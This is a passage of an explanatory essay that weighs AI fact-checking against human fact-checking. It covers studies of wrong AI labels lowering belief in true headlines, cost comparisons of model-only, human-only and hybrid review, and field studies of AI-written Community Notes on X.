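If half of the doubted posts are accurate, then half of the useful answers are "yes, this is true", which existing correction systems rarely say. Wack and Warren calculate that 8 per cent of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true", and the median was 1.1 per cent among organisations with at least 500 checks. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, is an exception at 74 per cent. Community Notes can't display a note that confirms a post, because its scoring code excludes such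 notes. Contributors still wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the sample, and 61 per cent of ratings marked them helpful, against 50 per cent for notes calling a post misleading.

Grok answered in a median of 59 seconds. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts showed a Community Note, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok was much faster and covered far more posts, but the comparison also depends on how its mistakes affect the people who read them.

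### What a wrong label does to readers

The best-known experiment on this used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw GPT-3.5's fact-checks, some could click to reveal those fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks written by people.

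GPT-3.5 labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. It did much worse on the true headlines, labelling three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false ones. The model's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, while human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline was 12.75 points lower than among people who saw no fact-check. When the model was unsure about a false headline, belief was 9 points higher, as if people had taken its uncertainty as mild support.

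The model caught 90 per cent of the false headlines but had little effect, partly because participants already doubted many of them. The human fact-checks worked almost entirely by raising belief in the true headlines, by nearly 16 points, and the model had confirmed only three of those. Labels that only mark headlines as false can't produce that gain, which Community Notes also lacks.

Newer models confirm true headlines far more often, but in the chatbot experiments by He and colleagues, a wrong verdict on a true headline still lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Readers evidently can't tell which verdicts are wrong, so the system's benefit depends on how many are right and how many are wrong. At a 2 per cent base rate, the model in the worked example produces more than five wrong "false" labels for each correct one.

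Unlabelled falsehoods can also do harm. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. The 200 false articles that the model misses might likewise seem more credible because they carry no label.

### Three ways to divide the work

The costs below are illustrative. They are for the same 100,000 articles, 2 per cent of them false, and the same model, which correctly labels 90 per cent of the true articles and 90 per cent of the false ones. A verdict from the model costs 20 cents, and a person's check takes an hour at $55. We assume for now that the person is always right.

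| Who decides | Cost | Accurate articles labelled false | False articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | $5,500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The model decides alone | $20,000 | 9,800 | 200 |
| The model sorts and people check its flags | $658,000 | 0 | 200 |

Checking everything by hand would take about 55 people working for a year, more than most fact-checking organisations have ever employed. It is better than automated sorting only if each of the 200 falsehoods that sorting misses would do more than about $24,000 of damage. A false polling date in a close election might do that much, but most false articles surely wouldn't.

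Letting the model decide alone saves another $638,000 but labels 9,800 accurate articles as false, so it is the better choice only if each wrong label does less than $65 of harm. If 10,000 people saw a wrong label and belief fell by 12.75 points, as in the experiment on headlines, roughly 1,275 fewer of them would believe something true, and $65 works out to about five cents for each lost belief. The publisher's lost readers and reputation add to the harm. For public labels on ordinary news, sorting with human review therefore seems more sensible. A researcher estimating how much false news a platform carries may be able to use the model alone, since nobody sees the individual labels, provided that the researcher corrects the total for the model's known error rates.

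Reviewing every flag is harder to justify when falsehoods are more common. If half of the 100,000 articles were false, checking all 50,000 flags would cost $2.75 million and remove 5,000 wrong ones, or $550 for each wrong label avoided. It might then be reasonable to check only the flags on widely read articles.

A platform can also change the threshold, as RealTiCheck's users can. If a more suspicious setting caught 99 per cent of false articles but passed only 70 per cent of accurate ones, reviewers would have to check 31,380 flagged articles. Catching the 180 additional false articles would cost almost $1.1 million more, or about $6,000 each.

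The assumption that people are always right is too generous, because professional checkers often disagree with one another. If they too are right 90 per cent of the time, checking everything by hand produces the same 9,800 wrong labels and 200 misses as the model, at 275 times the price. Using the model to sort claims for human review produces fewer wrong labels. If the reviewers' errors are independent of the model's, they let through 980 of its 9,800 wrong flags, but also reject 180 of its 1,800 correct ones. About 62 per cent of the published labels would then be right, up from 15.5 per cent for the model alone, but more than a third would still be wrong.

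The errors of a model and its human reviewer are unlikely to be independent, because people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the time this can waste when a person checks a machine's draft, as a fact-checker does when reviewing flags. A longer check is more likely to find a defect, with diminishing returns. In the paper's example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and undoing one that slips through takes ten hours, so checking is worthwhile whenever more than 0.85 per cent of drafts are defective. A reviewer who thinks the machine errs half as often as it does saves about three and a half minutes per draft but lets through twice as many defects. Other people then spend about five minutes per draft undoing the extra ones, so the reviewer looks faster although the work takes longer overall.

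### A field test on X

Community Notes has become a large trial of the third arrangement, except that the reviewers are volunteers. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI writers that propose notes, which go through the same rating process as human-written ones.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an automated note writer from November 2025 to January 2026 on posts that users had reported as possibly misleading. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether each post needed a note. It rejected 29 per cent of the posts as unlikely to mislead and another 7 per cent for lack of evidence. For the rest it wrote a note, which went through automatic checks on its links, length and tone. The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

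Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes helpful more often than the human notes. The advantage was about ten points among neutral raters and shrank towards both political extremes, faster on the right. When raters had judged both an AI and a human note on the same post, though, 71 per cent of the comparisons were ties and the AI note won 54 per cent of the rest, a small but real preference.

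X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes (13 per cent against 18), which Li and Bakker attribute to timing. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had reported a post, so its notes usually came after the human ones and collected fewer ratings, which the scoring system penalises. When they recalculated the scores using only raters who had seen every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes.

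Raters can find a note helpful even if it is inaccurate, and the study didn't check the notes against the facts. Raters who found fault with a note called it incorrect 24 per cent of the time for AI notes and 23 per cent for human ones. The AI's clearest weakness was choosing what to correct. Raters who were critical of an AI note said it wasn't needed 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for human notes, often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

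The R Street Institute studied all 24 AI accounts that wrote notes on X between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18 per cent of the AI notes and 9 per cent of the human ones. Including ratings of notes that X didn't display, it took 304 ratings for each AI note displayed and 908 for each human one. At the institute's estimate of a minute and a half per rating, that is nearly 23 hours of volunteers' time for a human note and 7.6 hours for an AI note, even though the AI note costs almost nothing to draft.

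The institute concludes that AI writers contributed labour worth between $577,000 and $3.4 million in seven months. This looks too high, because the figures match the cost of writing all 31,464 AI notes by hand, including the roughly four-fifths that X never displayed. The 5,673 displayed notes would have cost between about $104,000 and $625,000 to write, and the institute itself values the time that raters spent on AI notes at $646,500. By that reckoning, the AI notes used volunteer time worth more than the labour they saved, although human notes look even worse on the same measure. However, the volunteers are unpaid, and a correction may be worth far more than the labour of writing it.

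X's own writer economises on that time by filtering heavily before anyone rates anything. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe how their Community Writer handled the largest feed of posts in June 2026:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by a model that predicts whether a note could succeed | 116,649 |
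| Given a draft note | 76,787 |
| Given a submitted note, after further models had rejected weak drafts | 8,981 |
| Given a note that X displayed | 946 |

Even after this sorting, raters approved a note on only about one post in ten. Another model then tracks the ratings and withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. The Community Writer produced 52 per cent of all displayed notes that month and used 22 per cent of all ratings, so it used about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as everyone else.

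The first filter removes 83 per cent of the posts, including some that deserved a note by the raters' standard. The feed contained 73 per cent of the posts on which a human note eventually succeeded, and 56 per cent were left after filtering. This writer therefore never drafted notes for about a quarter of the deserving posts in the feed.

X displays 86 per cent more notes a day than it did before AI began writing them. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42 per cent had no human note. Another 30 per cent had no AI-proposed note, so people still find things the models miss. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a closer mixture of AI and human work that X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes.

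Human approval doesn't stop every error from spreading. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a Community Note saying that an MSNBC clip of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was really from 2017. The clip was current, and the note never got enough support to be displayed publicly. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. Such mistakes are more worrying when a few accounts write so many of the notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, so a flaw in one of them could affect thousands of notes.

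### Is manual checking over?

Caulfield thinks automated labelling is cheaper even after its errors are counted, based on his agent's overnight run. His claim is narrower than his title, though, since he expects fact-checkers to thrive as a profession once they supervise the machines.

Fact-checking organisations are more cautious. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 73 per cent expected AI to play a supporting role in their work over the next three years. Only 5.8 per cent expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9 per cent a year earlier. The organisations answered in February 2026, nine months before Caulfield wrote, and agents have improved a good deal since then. Over half had already built AI into their workflows, mostly for research and translation. The obstacles they named most often were ethical or editorial concerns (54 per cent), cost (49 per cent) and a shortage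 of reliable tools (45 per cent).

The two positions are closer than they sound. Caulfield writes that the agent's output needs human validation, and an organisation that validates every check before publishing could fairly call the agent's role supporting. They differ over how much work is left for the person. If validating each of his 82 checks took 20 minutes, one night's run would leave more than three working days of validation, which is still far less work than doing the research by hand. If a fact-checker came to trust the agent and spent two minutes on each check, validation would take under three hours, but nobody would know how many errors had gone through.

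The agent's price of 20 cents an article covers the model and the search, but not the human reporting behind the fact-checks it finds. Many of Caulfield's checks relied on older fact-checks, and the AI notes that R Street examined cited Reuters, Snopes, AFP and PolitiFact far more than human notes did. Fewer projects employed reporters to do this work in June 2026 than a year earlier.
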